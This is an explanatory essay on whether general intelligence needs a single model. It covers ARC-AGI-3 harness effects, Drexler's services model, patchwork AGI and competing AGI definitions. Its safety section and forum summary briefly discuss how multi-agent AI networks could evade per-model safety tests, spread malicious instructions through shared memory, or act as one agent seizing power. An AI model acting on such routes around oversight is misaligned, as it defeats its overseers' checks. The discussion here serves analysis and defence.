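The ARC Prize Foundation, a nonprofit that tests AI systems, built 135 games for ARC-AGI-3, a test it launched in March 2026. Only 25 are public, so that companies can't prepare their models for the rest. *ARC-AGI-3* (ARC Prize Foundation, 2026) describes games in which the player sees a grid of 64 by 64 coloured cells and can press a few keys or click on a cell. Nobody explains what the keys do or how to win. The games contain no words, numbers or familiar symbols, so a player can't get far on general knowledge. Later levels combine what the earlier ones taught.

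The score depends on how few moves the AI needs:

level score = (h / a)²

Here a is the number of moves the AI made, and h is roughly the median for the people who finished that level. If people typically need 10 moves and the AI takes 20, it scores 25 per cent. If it takes 100, it scores 1 per cent. Thinking costs nothing, however long it lasts. An AI that beats the human figure earns a limited bonus, which can offset a slower level in the same game but can't lift the game's score above 100 per cent. Later levels count for more, so for a game with five levels

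game score = (s₁ + 2s₂ + 3s₃ + 4s₄ + 5s₅) / 15

where s₁ is the score on level 1, and so on. An AI that matches people on the first three levels and then gets stuck scores 6/15, or 40 per cent. The final score is the average over all the games.

At the launch, the best model scored 0.5 per cent. ARC Prize's *Analyzing GPT-5.5 & Opus 4.7 with ARC-AGI-3* describes how two slightly later models went wrong. In one game, Claude Opus 4.7 finished the first level in 37 moves despite wrongly inferring that a click teleported its character. The level was easy enough that the mistake didn't matter. The second level required pushing things and matching shapes, and the model never recovered from the mistake.

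### What two changes to the harness did

In July 2026 GPT-5.6 Sol scored only 7.8 per cent on ARC-AGI-3, which puzzled OpenAI because the same model had solved old problems in mathematics. OpenAI's *How enabling two settings tripled our scores on the ARC-AGI-3 benchmark* (2026) attributes much of the low score to the harness around the model.

Sol reasons privately before each move. ARC Prize's harness discarded that reasoning after the move and kept only the moves and some brief notes, so Sol had to work out the game again on every turn. OpenAI's harness kept the reasoning.

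The other problem was that the harness deleted the oldest messages once the history passed 175,000 characters. At one character per cell, a screen takes 4,096 characters, so the history could hold about 42 screens. The model would lose its earliest moves first, and those often reveal what the keys do. OpenAI replaced the deletion with compaction, in which the model continues from a summary of the conversation.

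With both changes, Sol's score on the public games rose from 13.3 to 38.3 per cent, and it produced a sixth as much text. OpenAI estimates that the average human tester scored 48 per cent on those games. Poor memory therefore explained some of Sol's apparent inability to learn. But better memory alone would not have helped Opus 4.7 with its teleporting character, because the theory it would have retained was wrong.

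OpenAI concluded that tests rarely measure models in isolation. ARC Prize answered that uniform settings keep comparisons fair, according to The Decoder's *OpenAI claims GPT-5.6 Sol beats Opus 5 on ARC-AGI-3*. When OpenAI released GPT-6 Astra in September, ARC Prize tested it both ways on private games. ARC Prize's *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3* gives the results for each reasoning level a user can request.

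| Reasoning effort | Standard harness, per cent | Harness that keeps reasoning and condenses the history, per cent |
|---|---|---|
| None | 35.2 | 96.7 |
| Low | 17.5 | 98.0 |
| Medium | 38.6 | 98.4 |
| High | 54.8 | 99.9 |
| Extra high | 59.3 | 98.4 |
| Maximum | 62.7 | 98.6 |

The best scores were 62.7 and 99.9 per cent. With the second harness and maximum effort, Astra needed fewer moves than the human baseline on 96 per cent of levels. Even with no reasoning effort, it scored 96.7 per cent. There should then have been little private reasoning to keep, so a good record of the game may by itself account for much of the high score.

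A headline in The Next Web, *OpenAI's AGI number came from a harness, not the model*, overstates the harness's contribution. With the standard harness, Sol had scored 7.8 per cent and Astra scored 62.7, so the better model added about 55 points. The better harness added another 37, but a harness that helps a model remember is of little use if the model can't work out the rules.

ARC Prize now reports both scores because it thinks they measure different things. The standard harness compares models that all have the same minimal interface and must choose for themselves what to write down. The other score measures how well a model does with the memory features its maker designed for it. ARC Prize believes a future AGI should be able to manage with the standard harness. The choice of score also affects which model looks best. *ARC Prize 2026* (Faisal, 2026) reports that Claude Fable 5.2 leads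 with the standard harness at 81.2 per cent, ahead of GPT-6.2 Astra at 70.3. With its maker's memory features, GPT-6.2 Astra scored 100 per cent, while the highest figure for Fable 5.2 in ARC Prize's *Results* is 97.7.

### Whose notebook is it?

In 1998 the philosophers Andy Clark and David Chalmers imagined a man called Otto, who has Alzheimer's disease and keeps everything he needs to know in a notebook. When he wants to visit a museum, he looks up the address there. Clark and Chalmers argued that the notebook does for Otto what memory does for other people, so it should count as part of his mind, provided he always has it with him and trusts its contents. By the same reasoning, a harness that stores a model's own thoughts and returns them when needed is part of the intelligent system.

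But if a friend had filled Otto's notebook with the answers to an exam, we wouldn't give Otto credit for passing. ARC Prize originally kept special harnesses off its official leaderboard for this reason. To make the point, it published a harness that scores 100 per cent on the public games by replaying the moves of human players. Less extreme cases are harder to judge. With a harness that researchers had developed using a few of the public games, Claude Opus 4.6's score rose from 0 to 97.1 per cent on one game but stayed at 0 on another. The harness evidently contained a strategy that suited the first game but not the second.

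Retained reasoning and compaction are like a blank notebook because they contain nothing about any particular game. The line between model and harness also changes over time. Models at first had to be prompted to reason step by step, and companies later trained them to do it unprompted. The *ARC-AGI-3* paper predicts that the best general ideas from harnesses will also be built into models.

Astra could also add to its own system by writing new tools for each game, in a different harness that let it run code. For a maze with guards, it wrote one program to find routes, another to handle combat, a third to predict where the patrols would go and a fourth to check predictions against what happened. ARC Prize treats scores from this harness as the joint work of the model and its tools, since the human testers had no computer to program.

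This is a small version of what Drexler described, since Astra's weights stayed the same and the new skill ended up in a file. Someone who thinks that writing an accounting program doesn't count as learning accounting will also say that Astra didn't learn to predict patrols. But Astra had to understand the patrols before it could write the program, and it used the program's results in its next move.

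Other developers have built this way of working into the harness. In *Frontier Models with Our Harness Achieve ~99% on ARC-AGI-3 Public*, Zeng, Wang and colleagues describe a harness that makes the model write each game's rules as a program, test the program against what it has seen, and use it to plan. With unchanged weights, Claude Opus 4.8 and Fable 5 reached about 99 per cent on the public games. Opus played first, Fable replayed any game on which Opus scored below 80, and the better score counted. A hospital could not easily copy that arrangement, because it would have no such scores to show which diagnoses to redo.

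### Many specialists or one generalist?

A harness with one model is still mostly one model. The collection is a harder case because none of its three networks is more central than the others. Whether AI systems will look like the collection depends partly on cost. Companies will tend to choose several specialists or one generalist depending on which is cheaper to build and run for the same tasks at the same quality.

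In a 2020 podcast interview, AI governance researcher Ben Garfinkel gave some reasons to expect specialised AI systems. He said it was easier at the time to build two systems that each played one Atari game well than one system that played both. He also said that larger animals have more specialised cells and larger economies have more specialised workers.

GPT-3 had just appeared, and it was the main example for the other side in the online discussion that followed. GPT-3 was worse at many language tasks than the best system for each, but people could ask it for a translation or a summary in ordinary English, without learning to operate a separate program for each. They could also ask for something nobody had built a program to do. A dispatcher gives the collection the same convenience, but only for the tasks it covers.

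Garfinkel added three more advantages of generality. First, broad training helps when data is scarce. Shakespeare left only 154 sonnets, so it makes sense to train a sonnet-writing network on English in general first. If we had a trillion of his sonnets, the best approach might be to train it on nothing else. This favours broad training, though engineers could still turn the result into a narrow product. Second, a general system needs less coordination than a group of specialists. Three people who cook a meal together have to agree on who chops the onions and keep track of how far the others have got. Third, a company that can't foresee which tasks will come up may not have time to find or build a specialist for each. Garfinkel thought a defender of Drexler would reply that automated development could make new systems quickly and coordinate them well, but he wasn't sure this was convincing.

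Running costs favour specialists. Once a general model can do a task, engineers can often train a much smaller one to do the same thing. This pays if the system handles enough requests:

requests needed = cost of building the specialist / saving per request

If a small translation model costs a hospital $20,000 and saves two cents per leaflet, the hospital breaks even after a million leaflets. A large translation company might translate that many in a week, but one hospital probably never would. The small model also has to stay in use long enough to recover its cost, and like the adapters for Apple's model, it can become obsolete when a better or cheaper general model comes out.

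So the likely result is a mixture, with specialized models for common, predictable tasks and general models for rare or surprising ones. But the reasons for this mixture are economic, and they don't determine whether the models together make one intelligence.

### Had Drexler's forecast failed?

In 2023 Matthew Barnett, who studies the future of AI, argued online that Drexler's 2019 report had missed something important. He had taken the report to mean that companies would train a new model from scratch for each task, though he accepted that Drexler might not have intended this. By 2023 companies were instead adapting a few large pretrained models to everything.

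Barnett illustrated the difference with invented figures. Suppose that automating any task from scratch costs $1 trillion. Companies would then automate the most profitable tasks first and take a long time to reach the rest. Now suppose that a general model costs $999 billion and each adaptation only $1 billion. In billions of dollars, the cost for n tasks becomes

cost per task = 1 + 999/n

which has the same form as Baxter's formula for examples. For a hundred tasks, it comes to about $11 billion each. Automation might then come in one large wave, after a long period in which little seemed to happen.

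Barnett thought this was a reason to update Drexler's picture without abandoning it. He still credited Drexler with predicting millions of AI systems rather than one huge system that acts as a unit. A critic replied that Drexler had got exactly this wrong, because the field could have developed as a market of separate modules but had instead produced three big laboratories with three big models.

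The argument depended on how to count identical copies. The critic pointed out that all copies of ChatGPT had much the same values and the same memories from training. When OpenAI upgraded the model, every copy improved at once. The copies had no rival factions, and a human probably had more internal conflict. The critic thought that if such a system ever tried to seize power, it would act as something close to a single agent.

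Barnett answered that the copies didn't act together. The neurons in a brain jointly control one body, whereas each copy of GPT-4 answered its own user and then stopped. This is what Drexler meant by a bounded service. Different instructions could also give two copies somewhat different values. The critic accused Barnett of retreating to a weaker claim, arguing that nobody had doubted that an AI could run as many copies.

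Both descriptions of the copies were accurate, because a model's copies are one thing in some respects and many in others. A new edition of a textbook changes every copy sold from then on, but a note that a student writes in her own copy doesn't appear in anyone else's. Likewise, the copies of a model share everything that training stored in the weights, but information that one copy receives during a conversation stays in that conversation unless somebody stores it where the other copies can access it.

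Other participants thought Barnett and his critic were testing Drexler against claims he hadn't made. One remembered Drexler saying that the whole ecosystem of services could fit on one floor of DeepMind's building, so the small number of companies proves little. Another noted that Drexler's report allows a service to have broad knowledge and a narrow job, as a human translator does.

Drexler was still wrong to expect mostly specialised systems. But the critic had said that the world would look somewhat like Drexler's if different companies owned millions of different fine-tuned versions of the largest models. The critic saw no sign of this coming. By 2026, Qwen alone had more than 100,000 public derivatives, although it is not among the very strongest models.

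### Teams of the same model

In 2026 engineers often combine general models into teams whose members differ more in their instructions and tools than in what they know. *No Silver Bullets for Top-Ranked ARC-AGI-2 & 3 Agents* (Frieder, 2026) describes a system built on one Qwen model. For ARC-AGI-2, a test made up of puzzles on coloured grids, several agents independently write programs that might explain the examples, and another agent inspects their solutions and revises the answers. For the games in ARC-AGI-3, each agent keeps files of the rules it has confirmed, the ideas it has ruled out and the scripts it may need again. These files remain available when the agent's context fills up. The model's weights do not change during a game, yet the system scored 75.6 per cent on the competition's public leaderboard.

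This separates role from training, which usually go together when people specialise. A surgeon and an anaesthetist have different jobs and different training. In a team of Qwen agents, the one that reviews solutions could equally have written them, and the engineer can swap the agents' roles by changing a few lines of text. The agents divide the labour without dividing much of the knowledge, so Ngo's objection that separate services would have to duplicate the same faculties has little force against this arrangement.

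Teams of agents aren't always better than a stronger model alone. ARC Prize's *ARC-AGI Community Leaderboard* lists a system called DreamTeam, in which six agents with fixed roles share files and build a program together that simulates the game. In May 2026 it scored 38.1 per cent on the public games. Two months later, Sol alone scored 38.3 per cent on the same games with OpenAI's two settings. The two systems used different models, so we can't tell how much DreamTeam gained from its six roles. But a team that takes months to design may become unnecessary when the next model is released.

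### General intelligence as a patchwork

In *Distributional AGI Safety*, Tomašev, Franklin and colleagues (2025) argue that the first AGI may be a network of agents, none of which is an AGI, an idea they call the patchwork AGI hypothesis. In their example, an orchestrator must produce a report on a company's finances. It asks one agent to search for news and official filings, another to extract the revenue and profit from them, and a third to write code that analyses the trend. It then combines the results. The group can do financial analysis, although no member has all the necessary skills.

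The argument for expecting this is largely economic. The best model is too expensive for most tasks, so businesses buy cheaper agents that are good enough, and developers supply agents for every niche. Shared protocols, such as Anthropic's Model Context Protocol for connecting models to tools and data, let the agents find and use one another's skills. The network might become generally intelligent gradually, as skills accumulate, or suddenly, when somebody introduces a better orchestrator. It might not need an orchestrator if agents can buy skills from one another directly.

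Tomašev and colleagues at Google DeepMind wrote in December 2025 that no single model came close to having all the abilities an AGI would need, and that most models failed at software tasks longer than about three hours. Models now often finish tasks that would take a skilled person a day or more, and a single model can search for the filings, read them, analyse the trend and write the report. The cost argument still applies, but general models have become less dependent on other systems for abilities they lack.

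Tomašev and colleagues suggest counting a network as a patchwork AGI if it routinely solves problems that no member could solve alone, across a wide enough range of subjects. The range matters because a translator and a chess program can together solve a chess problem written in Portuguese, which neither could do alone, yet nobody would call the pair generally intelligent. Human help complicates the test, since almost any network could pass with enough of it. Tomašev and colleagues would still count a network that hires people for narrow or physical jobs as a patchwork AGI, in a weaker sense, as long as the network sets the objectives and coordinates the work itself.

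They also draw on the philosophers Christian List and Philip Pettit, who argue that a group can be an agent with beliefs and goals of its own. A simple vote can produce such an agent. Suppose three agents advise on a drug, which a hospital should use only if it is both safe and effective.

| | Is it safe? | Is it effective? | Should the hospital use it? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Agent 1 | Yes | Yes | Yes |
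| Agent 2 | Yes | No | No |
| Agent 3 | No | Yes | No |
| Majority | Yes | Yes | No |

If the group votes on safety and effectiveness separately and then draws its conclusion from those votes, it recommends the drug, although two of its three members oppose doing so. To be consistent, the group must sometimes adopt a view that most of its members reject. So we can't predict what the group will do just by examining each agent separately. *From AGI to ASI* (2026) applies the same theory to fully automated companies, and adds that in the extreme case all the agents could be copies of one base agent.

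### When do many parts count as one system?

A shared name or owner doesn't make many parts one system. Four properties seem to matter more, and a system can have each to a greater or lesser degree.

Common memory means that each part can use what the others record. Common goals mean that the parts work towards the same end and that something settles conflicts between them. Coordination is automatic if the system passes work between its parts without a person's help. The most demanding property is learning that reaches every part, so that a lesson or correction in one task improves performance on every other task it applies to.

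| | Toolkit | Collection | Single model | Team of copies with shared files |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Common memory | No | Only if engineers add a database | Yes for training, no for separate conversations | Yes |
| Common goals | No, a separate loss for each network | No, a separate loss for each network | Partly, through joint training | Yes, during a shared task |
| Automatic coordination | No, engineers do it | Only the choice of network | Yes, within one conversation | Yes |
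| Learning that reaches every part | No | No | Sometimes, through further training | Yes for written facts, no for skills that need new weights |

The toolkit has none of these properties. Its networks share an origin, but nothing connects them afterwards. If it is part of a general intelligence, the rest of that intelligence is the engineers or agents who run it.

The collection does a little better, because its dispatcher can send a Portuguese sentence to the translator and a chess position to the chess network. But if a user submits a chess problem in Portuguese, the dispatcher has to identify that the task needs both networks, run them in the right order, and pass the translated problem from one to the other. A language model in the dispatcher's place could do this and also keep a record of each network's results. The collection would then have some shared memory and automatic coordination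 without any change to its specialists, but most of its general intelligence would probably be in the new dispatcher.

The single model does not have all four properties. Suppose a hospital uses two copies of it. A doctor corrects one copy, telling it that a certain drug interaction involves only the slow-release pill. The other copy, which is booking appointments, doesn't receive the correction. In a team with shared files, the first copy would write the correction down and the second could read it a moment later. Engineers could train the single model on the correction instead, but that takes longer, and edits to a model's weights often fail to change the answers that depend on the edited fact.

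Files also have limits. An agent must think to look in them, and although they can record information such as a cycling route, they are a poor way to pass on some skills, such as how to balance on a bicycle.

General intelligence therefore doesn't have to sit in a single model, and a single model may need outside memory to keep track of its own work. GPT-6 Astra had the same weights in both of ARC Prize's tests. With the standard harness, it resembled Henry Molaison because it was capable but lost access to most of its recent reasoning. Anyone who counts Molaison as generally intelligent can say the same of Astra with either harness. But for a week-long job, an employer would want the version that can remember work from earlier in the week.

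### Why the answer matters for safety

Drexler and Ngo disagreed about the structure of future AI largely because they were thinking about its dangers. Much early work on AI risk assumed a single agent that pursues one open-ended goal and resists anyone who gets in its way. According to Ngo's summary in *Comments on Comprehensive AI Services*, Drexler thought a system of services would be less dangerous. Each service would aim only to complete its current task, and nothing in the system would aim to control the distant future. Services could compete with one another or criticise one another's work. They could also help governments detect and prevent attempts to build the more dangerous kind of agent.

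Ngo agreed such a system would be less likely to cause a catastrophe, but he doubted it would stay that way. A chief executive who can't improve on an AI's advice slows the company down, so the company faces pressure to remove her. The services might then merge into one system with a goal such as maximising shareholder value. Even if they remained separate, something would have to combine them for new tasks, and an overseer that makes long plans and directs thousands of services could be as dangerous as the single agent. Ngo reports that Drexler accepted that the drift towards a merged system was a serious danger. Ngo also expected unified agents to overtake the services eventually, because they would be more efficient.

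The four properties that make many parts into one system are useful to its owner but can also make it harder to control. Common memory lets a correction spread, but it can spread a mistake or a malicious instruction just as fast. Copies of one model coordinate easily but are likely to have the same blind spots, so having one copy check another protects less than using a model from a different company. Tomašev and colleagues add that most safety methods examine one model at a time. If dangerous abilities appear only when many agents work together, every agent in an unsafe network could pass its own test. They propose keeping such networks in controlled markets, separate from the open internet and real financial systems, with people checking what the agents do before it affects anything outside.

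## What do definitions of AGI say about shared machinery?

Whether connected parts count as artificial general intelligence depends on what the term means, and the people who use it have never agreed. A survey nearly two decades ago found more than seventy definitions of intelligence alone. Aguilera Briones (2026), in *Definitional alignment before capability alignment*, argues that the best-known definitions of AGI measure different quantities, so better evidence about AI systems won't make them agree. Aguilera Briones tested this on the claim that current models are AGI because they outperform a well-educated adult at many cognitive tasks. On evidence from 2024 and 2025, the claim was supported under one family of definitions but not under three others. It couldn't be judged under a fifth, based on economic value, without data on how much human work the models could replace. One person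 did all the scoring, so another scorer might get different results.

Few definitions mention how a system is built, so we usually have to infer from their wording what they imply for the toolkit, the collection and the single model. All three systems are too narrow to be AGI if they cover only translation, X-rays and chess. Suppose instead that engineers can use the toolkit to train a network for any of thousands of tasks, that the collection already contains thousands of trained networks, and that the single model has trained on the same tasks.

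### Reward in every possible environment

In 2007 Shane Legg, later a co-founder of DeepMind, and Marcus Hutter, who had supervised his doctorate, proposed a formula for the intelligence of any agent:

Υ(π) = Σ 2^(−K(μ)) V(π, μ)

Here π is the agent and μ is an environment, such as a maze or a game, that gives the agent observations and rewards. V(π, μ) is the agent's expected total reward in that environment, on a scale from 0 to 1. K(μ) is the environment's Kolmogorov complexity, the length of the shortest program that simulates it. The sum covers every environment that a computer could simulate, and the factor 2^(−K(μ)) gives simpler environments more weight. The result, Υ, is the agent's intelligence.

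Suppose there were only two environments, with programs of three and five bits. Their weights would be 1/8 and 1/32. An agent that earned 0.8 in the first and 0.4 in the second would score 0.8/8 + 0.4/32, or about 0.11.

The formula scores agents only on their rewards, so two agents that always act alike get the same score, whatever is inside them. The collection would get the same score as the single model if it gave the same responses. The toolkit has no score of its own, because it does nothing until somebody runs it. An agent that used the toolkit to train networks and then acted on their outputs would have a score, but that score would apply to the whole system.

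Learning matters indirectly, because an agent in an unfamiliar environment has to find out which actions bring rewards, and the formula covers so many environments that nearly all would be unfamiliar. A collection of frozen networks would do badly in most of them, even if each network were very good at its own job.

Nobody can calculate the score exactly, because no program can find K for every environment. Bennett (2025), in *What the F\*ck Is Artificial General Intelligence?*, describes a more basic problem, which is that a program's length depends on the language it is written in, and a suitable choice of language can make any agent score as optimal. Bennett also argues that software has no fixed level of intelligence by itself, since its success depends on the machine that runs it and on the environment. For example, GPT-6 Astra scored 62.7 or 99.9 per cent on ARC-AGI-3, depending on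 its harness.

Bennett would count a system as AGI if it adapted at least as generally as a human scientist. This standard doesn't require a single network, and Bennett discusses architectures such as Hyperon, which combines neural networks with separate modules for logic and memory.

### Learning from little experience

François Chollet, who created the ARC tests, thinks it is a mistake to measure intelligence by skill alone, because developers can buy skill with enough data or by programming in their own knowledge. In 2019 he defined intelligence as the efficiency with which a system acquires new skills. Leaving out some details, his formula is

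intelligence = average over tasks of [difficulty / (prior knowledge + experience)]

Difficulty here means how far the task differs from anything the system has already seen. Suppose two systems learn to play a card game equally well. The game has a difficulty of 0.6, and both systems start with one unit of relevant knowledge. If the first needs two units of experience, it scores 0.6/(1 + 2) = 0.2. If the second needs 11, it scores 0.6/(1 + 11) = 0.05. The first is four times as intelligent on this task, even though both play equally well.

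Chollet's formal model attributes skill to the "skill program" that does a task, and intelligence to the system that produces the program. The model fits the toolkit well, because the toolkit's translator would be a skill program. Chollet's model therefore has much the same structure as Drexler's third premise, that a process can develop a capability by building it into something else.

The toolkit would get a low score. It starts every task from random weights and needs many examples, and the engineers contribute a good deal of prior knowledge when they choose the data and the loss. The frozen collection would score even lower, because it can't acquire any new skill. The single model could score well if it learned new tasks from a few examples. A system that reuses what it knows will usually need less experience, though shared understanding isn't a requirement.

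ARC Prize defines AGI more briefly, as a system that can efficiently acquire new skills outside its training data. Its ARC-AGI-3 games measure efficiency by the number of moves a model makes, so heavy spending on training beforehand doesn't lower the model's score. Chollet's formula would count some of that training against the model.

### Paid work and percentiles

OpenAI's 2018 charter defines AGI as "highly autonomous systems that outperform humans at most economically valuable work". This wording doesn't rule out a collection of systems, though the plural may be accidental. Thousands of specialised networks that did most paid work better than people, and passed jobs between themselves without help, would seem to qualify. The toolkit on its own would not, because it isn't autonomous. If agents found the work, gathered the data and trained the networks, the agents and the toolkit together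 could qualify.

It is unclear what "most" means in the charter's definition, or whether physical work counts. A system that could replace accountants and programmers but not cleaners or carers would cover a larger share of work measured by wages than by hours.

Hendrycks, Song and colleagues (2025), in *A Definition of AGI*, mention reports that OpenAI and Microsoft had considered an even simpler economic test, which would count an AI as AGI if it could generate $100 billion in profit. They object that a narrow technology such as the iPhone can earn billions without being generally intelligent. Likewise, a company could use the toolkit to build one extremely popular translator and earn billions from it, but the translator would still be a narrow technology.

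Google DeepMind's 2023 paper *Levels of AGI* separates how well a system performs from how many kinds of task it can do. An "Emerging" AGI is at least as good as an unskilled person across a wide range of non-physical tasks. A "Competent" one is at least as good as the median skilled adult at most such tasks. Higher levels begin at the 90th percentile, the 99th percentile, and above all humans. DeepMind placed ChatGPT and similar models at the Emerging level that year. According to Aguilera Briones, the Competent level is closest to what most people had previously meant by AGI.

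DeepMind's first principle was to judge capabilities and ignore the processes behind them. This is one of the few explicit statements about structure in these definitions, and under it the collection can't be ruled out just for being a collection. However, the tasks are supposed to include learning new skills, which the frozen collection can't do.

### Ten specialists with a perfect score

Hendrycks and colleagues define AGI as an AI whose mental abilities are at least as broad and strong as those of a well-educated adult. To measure this, they adapted human tests based on the Cattell–Horn–Carroll theory, which places several broad abilities below Spearman's g. They chose ten abilities and weighted them equally.

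| Ability (10 points each) | GPT-4 | GPT-5 |
|---|---|---|
| General knowledge | 8 | 9 |
| Reading and writing | 6 | 10 |
| Mathematics | 4 | 10 |
| Reasoning about new problems | 0 | 7 |
| Working memory | 2 | 4 |
| Storing long-term memories | 0 | 0 |
| Retrieving long-term memories | 4 | 4 |
| Vision | 0 | 4 |
| Hearing and speech | 0 | 6 |
| Speed | 3 | 3 |
| Total, per cent | 27 | 57 |

GPT-5 dates from 2025, so its 57 per cent is useful for understanding the method but says little about today's best models.

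Because the total is a plain average, ten specialist networks could together qualify as one general system. Suppose each network gets full marks for one ability and none for the others, so it scores 10 per cent on its own. If a dispatcher sends every question to the right network, the combined system scores 100 per cent, which is AGI by this definition.

Passing the tests this way would be harder than it sounds because, as Hendrycks and colleagues point out, most complex tasks need several abilities at once. To follow a film, for example, a viewer must see, hear and remember, so three of the specialists would have to exchange information while it played. Long-term memory would be an even bigger problem, because one test checks whether a system applies a user's corrections later without a reminder. A memory specialist could store the correction, but the other nine networks would also have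 to use it. A system might therefore need at least a shared memory to get full marks, although it could get 90 per cent without one.

Hendrycks and colleagues acknowledge that a system that scored 90 per cent overall but zero for memory storage would have a kind of amnesia. They recommend publishing all ten scores along with the total. They also warn about "capability contortions", in which a system uses a strong ability to make up for a weak one. A model with no lasting memory may reread a very long record of its work, and a model with unreliable recall may search a database. The hospital's shared database of drug interactions would probably count as such a contortion. But they don't object to add-on parts as such, since they suggest that a long-term memory might be a LoRA adapter that keeps changing as the system gains experience.

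### Penalising uneven abilities

Fourati (2025), in *A Coherence-Based Measure of AGI*, replaces the plain average with a family of averages, most of which punish weak spots. If the scores are s₁ to sₙ, then

average = ((s₁ᵖ + … + sₙᵖ) / n)^(1/p)

The exponent p controls how much a high score can make up for a low one. At p = 1, the formula gives the arithmetic mean. As p approaches 0, it gives the geometric mean, which multiplies the n scores and takes the nth root. At p = −1, it gives the harmonic mean, which divides n by the sum of 1/s for each score s.

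Take a system that scores 0.9 on one ability and 0.1 on another:

- arithmetic mean = (0.9 + 0.1)/2 = 0.50
- geometric mean = √(0.9 × 0.1) = 0.30
- harmonic mean = 2/(1/0.9 + 1/0.1) = 0.18

A system that scored 0.5 on both would get 0.50 each time.

The coherence measure is the average of the result over all values of p from −1 to 1. GPT-5 gets 58 per cent at p = 1 (one percentage point more than Hendrycks and colleagues gave it), 50 per cent at p = 0.5, 16 per cent at p = 0, and almost nothing at p = −0.5 and p = −1. On the coherence measure, GPT-5 gets 24 per cent and GPT-4 gets 7 per cent.

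Most of GPT-5's fall comes from its zero for storing memories. Fourati tried raising that score to 30 per cent, which would add only three points to the arithmetic mean but lift the geometric mean from 16 to about 55 per cent. A true zero would make the geometric mean zero, so Fourati replaces zeros with a millionth of full marks. Replacing them with a thousandth instead would raise GPT-5's geometric mean from 16 to about 31 per cent without any change in the model's abilities.

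The result also depends on how finely the examiner divides an ability. GPT-5 scores 70 per cent for reasoning about new problems if we take an ordinary average of the scores for each part of that ability, using the original weights. The geometric mean with the same weights is 19 per cent, because GPT-5 scored zero on one small part, working out an unstated rule from feedback.

Fourati notes that 24 per cent is much closer than 58 to GPT-5's results on ARC-AGI-2, where its best version scored about 18. This is weak support, since there is no reason to expect percentages on the two tests to match. The measure also underrates some people. A deaf adult who got full marks for nine abilities and nothing for hearing would have a geometric mean of only 25 per cent, yet nobody would doubt her general intelligence.

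Still, the measure exposes serious gaps that a plain average hides. But it can't show whether a system is unified, because separate networks can also have balanced scores. Three unrelated networks that each scored 0.9 at their own task would together get 0.9 for every value of p.

### A ban on cobbled-together systems

Among these definitions, only Metaculus' *When will the first weakly general AI system be devised* (2020), a question on a public forecasting site, explicitly requires a single system to pass all four of its tests. The system must do well in a conversation test of the kind Alan Turing proposed and on questions about ambiguous pronouns. It must also solve the mathematics section of an American college entrance exam from pictures of the pages, and learn *Montezuma's Revenge*, an old video game, in under 100 hours of play.

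The rules require the system to be "unified", meaning that it can, for example, explain its reasoning on an exam problem or report its progress in the game. It must not be "cobbled together as a set of sub-systems" that each specialise in one of the tasks. The toolkit and the collection therefore fail this requirement, but the single model may meet it.

Forecasters disagree about how much this rule achieves. One critic argued that somebody could fine-tune an existing language model for the four tests. The system would be unified because the same weights would handle all four, but it might be bad at a fifth. A defender replied that the four tests are so different that any unified system able to pass them would be general enough to do many other things, and that nobody seemed to be training a model just to pass them. The critic is right about the wording, which limits the number of past exams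 in the training data but doesn't forbid training for the tests. The experiments on mathematics training also suggest that gains in a few subjects may not carry over to others.

The critic also assumed that a single network has no separate subsystems, which is doubtful because Han and colleagues found largely different neurons for language and formal reasoning inside single models. The ban on subsystems would also exclude a collection that can do everything "unified" is supposed to imply. For example, if a language model acted as the dispatcher and read its specialists' records, it could explain an exam answer and report progress in the game.

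In July 2026 the question was still open, and the median forecast from about 1,800 people on Metaculus was 3 September 2027. About a year earlier it had been 7 February 2027. The date may have moved later even as AI improved because the question can't close until somebody runs all four tests, including the right kind of conversation test.

Another question on the site asks when an AI system could build a programming system that can write a speech recogniser from scratch. This comes close to describing an automated toolkit. Some commenters think it is already possible, because a language model can download public recordings and write a standard training script of under 100 lines. Others think "from scratch" means the system must invent a new design rather than apply a known one.

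### What European law regulates

The EU's AI Act regulates the reusable component, though it doesn't define AGI. It defines a "general-purpose AI model" as one that shows significant generality, can competently do a wide range of distinct tasks, and can be integrated into many different systems. A "general-purpose AI system" is based on such a model and can serve a variety of purposes. The Act treats the model as only part of a system, which also needs components such as a user interface. This is close to the distinction between a model and its harness.

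The law therefore puts some duties on the company that trains a base model, even if other companies build all the products. A hospital that adds a small adapter doesn't normally take on those duties. Under the European Commission's guidelines, a company that modifies a model generally becomes its provider only if the modification takes more than a third as much computation as the original training did.

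Under the Act, a general-purpose system must be based on a general-purpose model, so the collection apparently wouldn't qualify, even if its thousands of narrow networks could together do more than any single model. The toolkit isn't a trained model. The single model would fit the definition well. The Act comes closer than the other definitions to treating shared weights as what is general, but its purpose is to assign responsibility, and a model doesn't have to be intelligent to qualify.

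### The verdicts together

In this table, each system covers thousands of tasks.

| Definition | Toolkit | Collection | Single model | Explicit or inferred? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Legg and Hutter | No score, since it doesn't act | Low in unfamiliar environments | Higher, if it can learn as it acts | Inferred, though the formula clearly uses only rewards |
| Chollet and ARC Prize | Low, since it needs many examples and much human help | None, since it learns nothing new | High, if it learns new tasks quickly | Inferred |
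| OpenAI | No, since it isn't autonomous | Yes, if it does most paid work without help | Yes, on the same condition | Inferred |
| DeepMind | No, since engineers must run it | Broad enough, but can't learn new skills | Yes, if it can also learn new skills | DeepMind explicitly ignores internal processes, the rest is inferred |
| Hendrycks and colleagues | No, since it has no abilities before training | Up to 90 per cent without lasting memory | Up to 90 per cent without lasting memory | Inferred |
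| Fourati | No, for the same reason | Heavily penalised for the missing memory | Penalised equally | Inferred |
| Metaculus | No, since it makes separate programs | No, since it consists of specialised subsystems | Yes, if it passes the four tests | Explicit for the collection, otherwise inferred |
| EU AI Act | Not a model | Apparently not, unless it contains a general-purpose model | Yes, a general-purpose model | Inferred from the legal terms |

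The toolkit doesn't qualify as it stands under any of these definitions. It comes closest under Chollet's, because he attributes intelligence to whatever produces the skill. Whether the collection qualifies depends mainly on whether a definition requires learning, and only Metaculus's definition excludes the collection for having separate parts.

### Has AGI already arrived?

In February 2026, Chen, Belkin and two colleagues at the University of California San Diego argued in *Nature* that AGI already exists. *Does AI already have human-level intelligence?* starts from the common idea that a generally intelligent system can do almost all the cognitive tasks that a person can. Johnson, writing for the university, describes the three levels of evidence they use. The first is roughly what Turing asked for, including ordinary conversation. The second includes gold medals at olympiads and PhD-level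 problems in several fields, and the third requires revolutionary discoveries. They concluded that the best language models had reached the first two levels, and that it would be unfair to demand the third because hardly any person reaches it.

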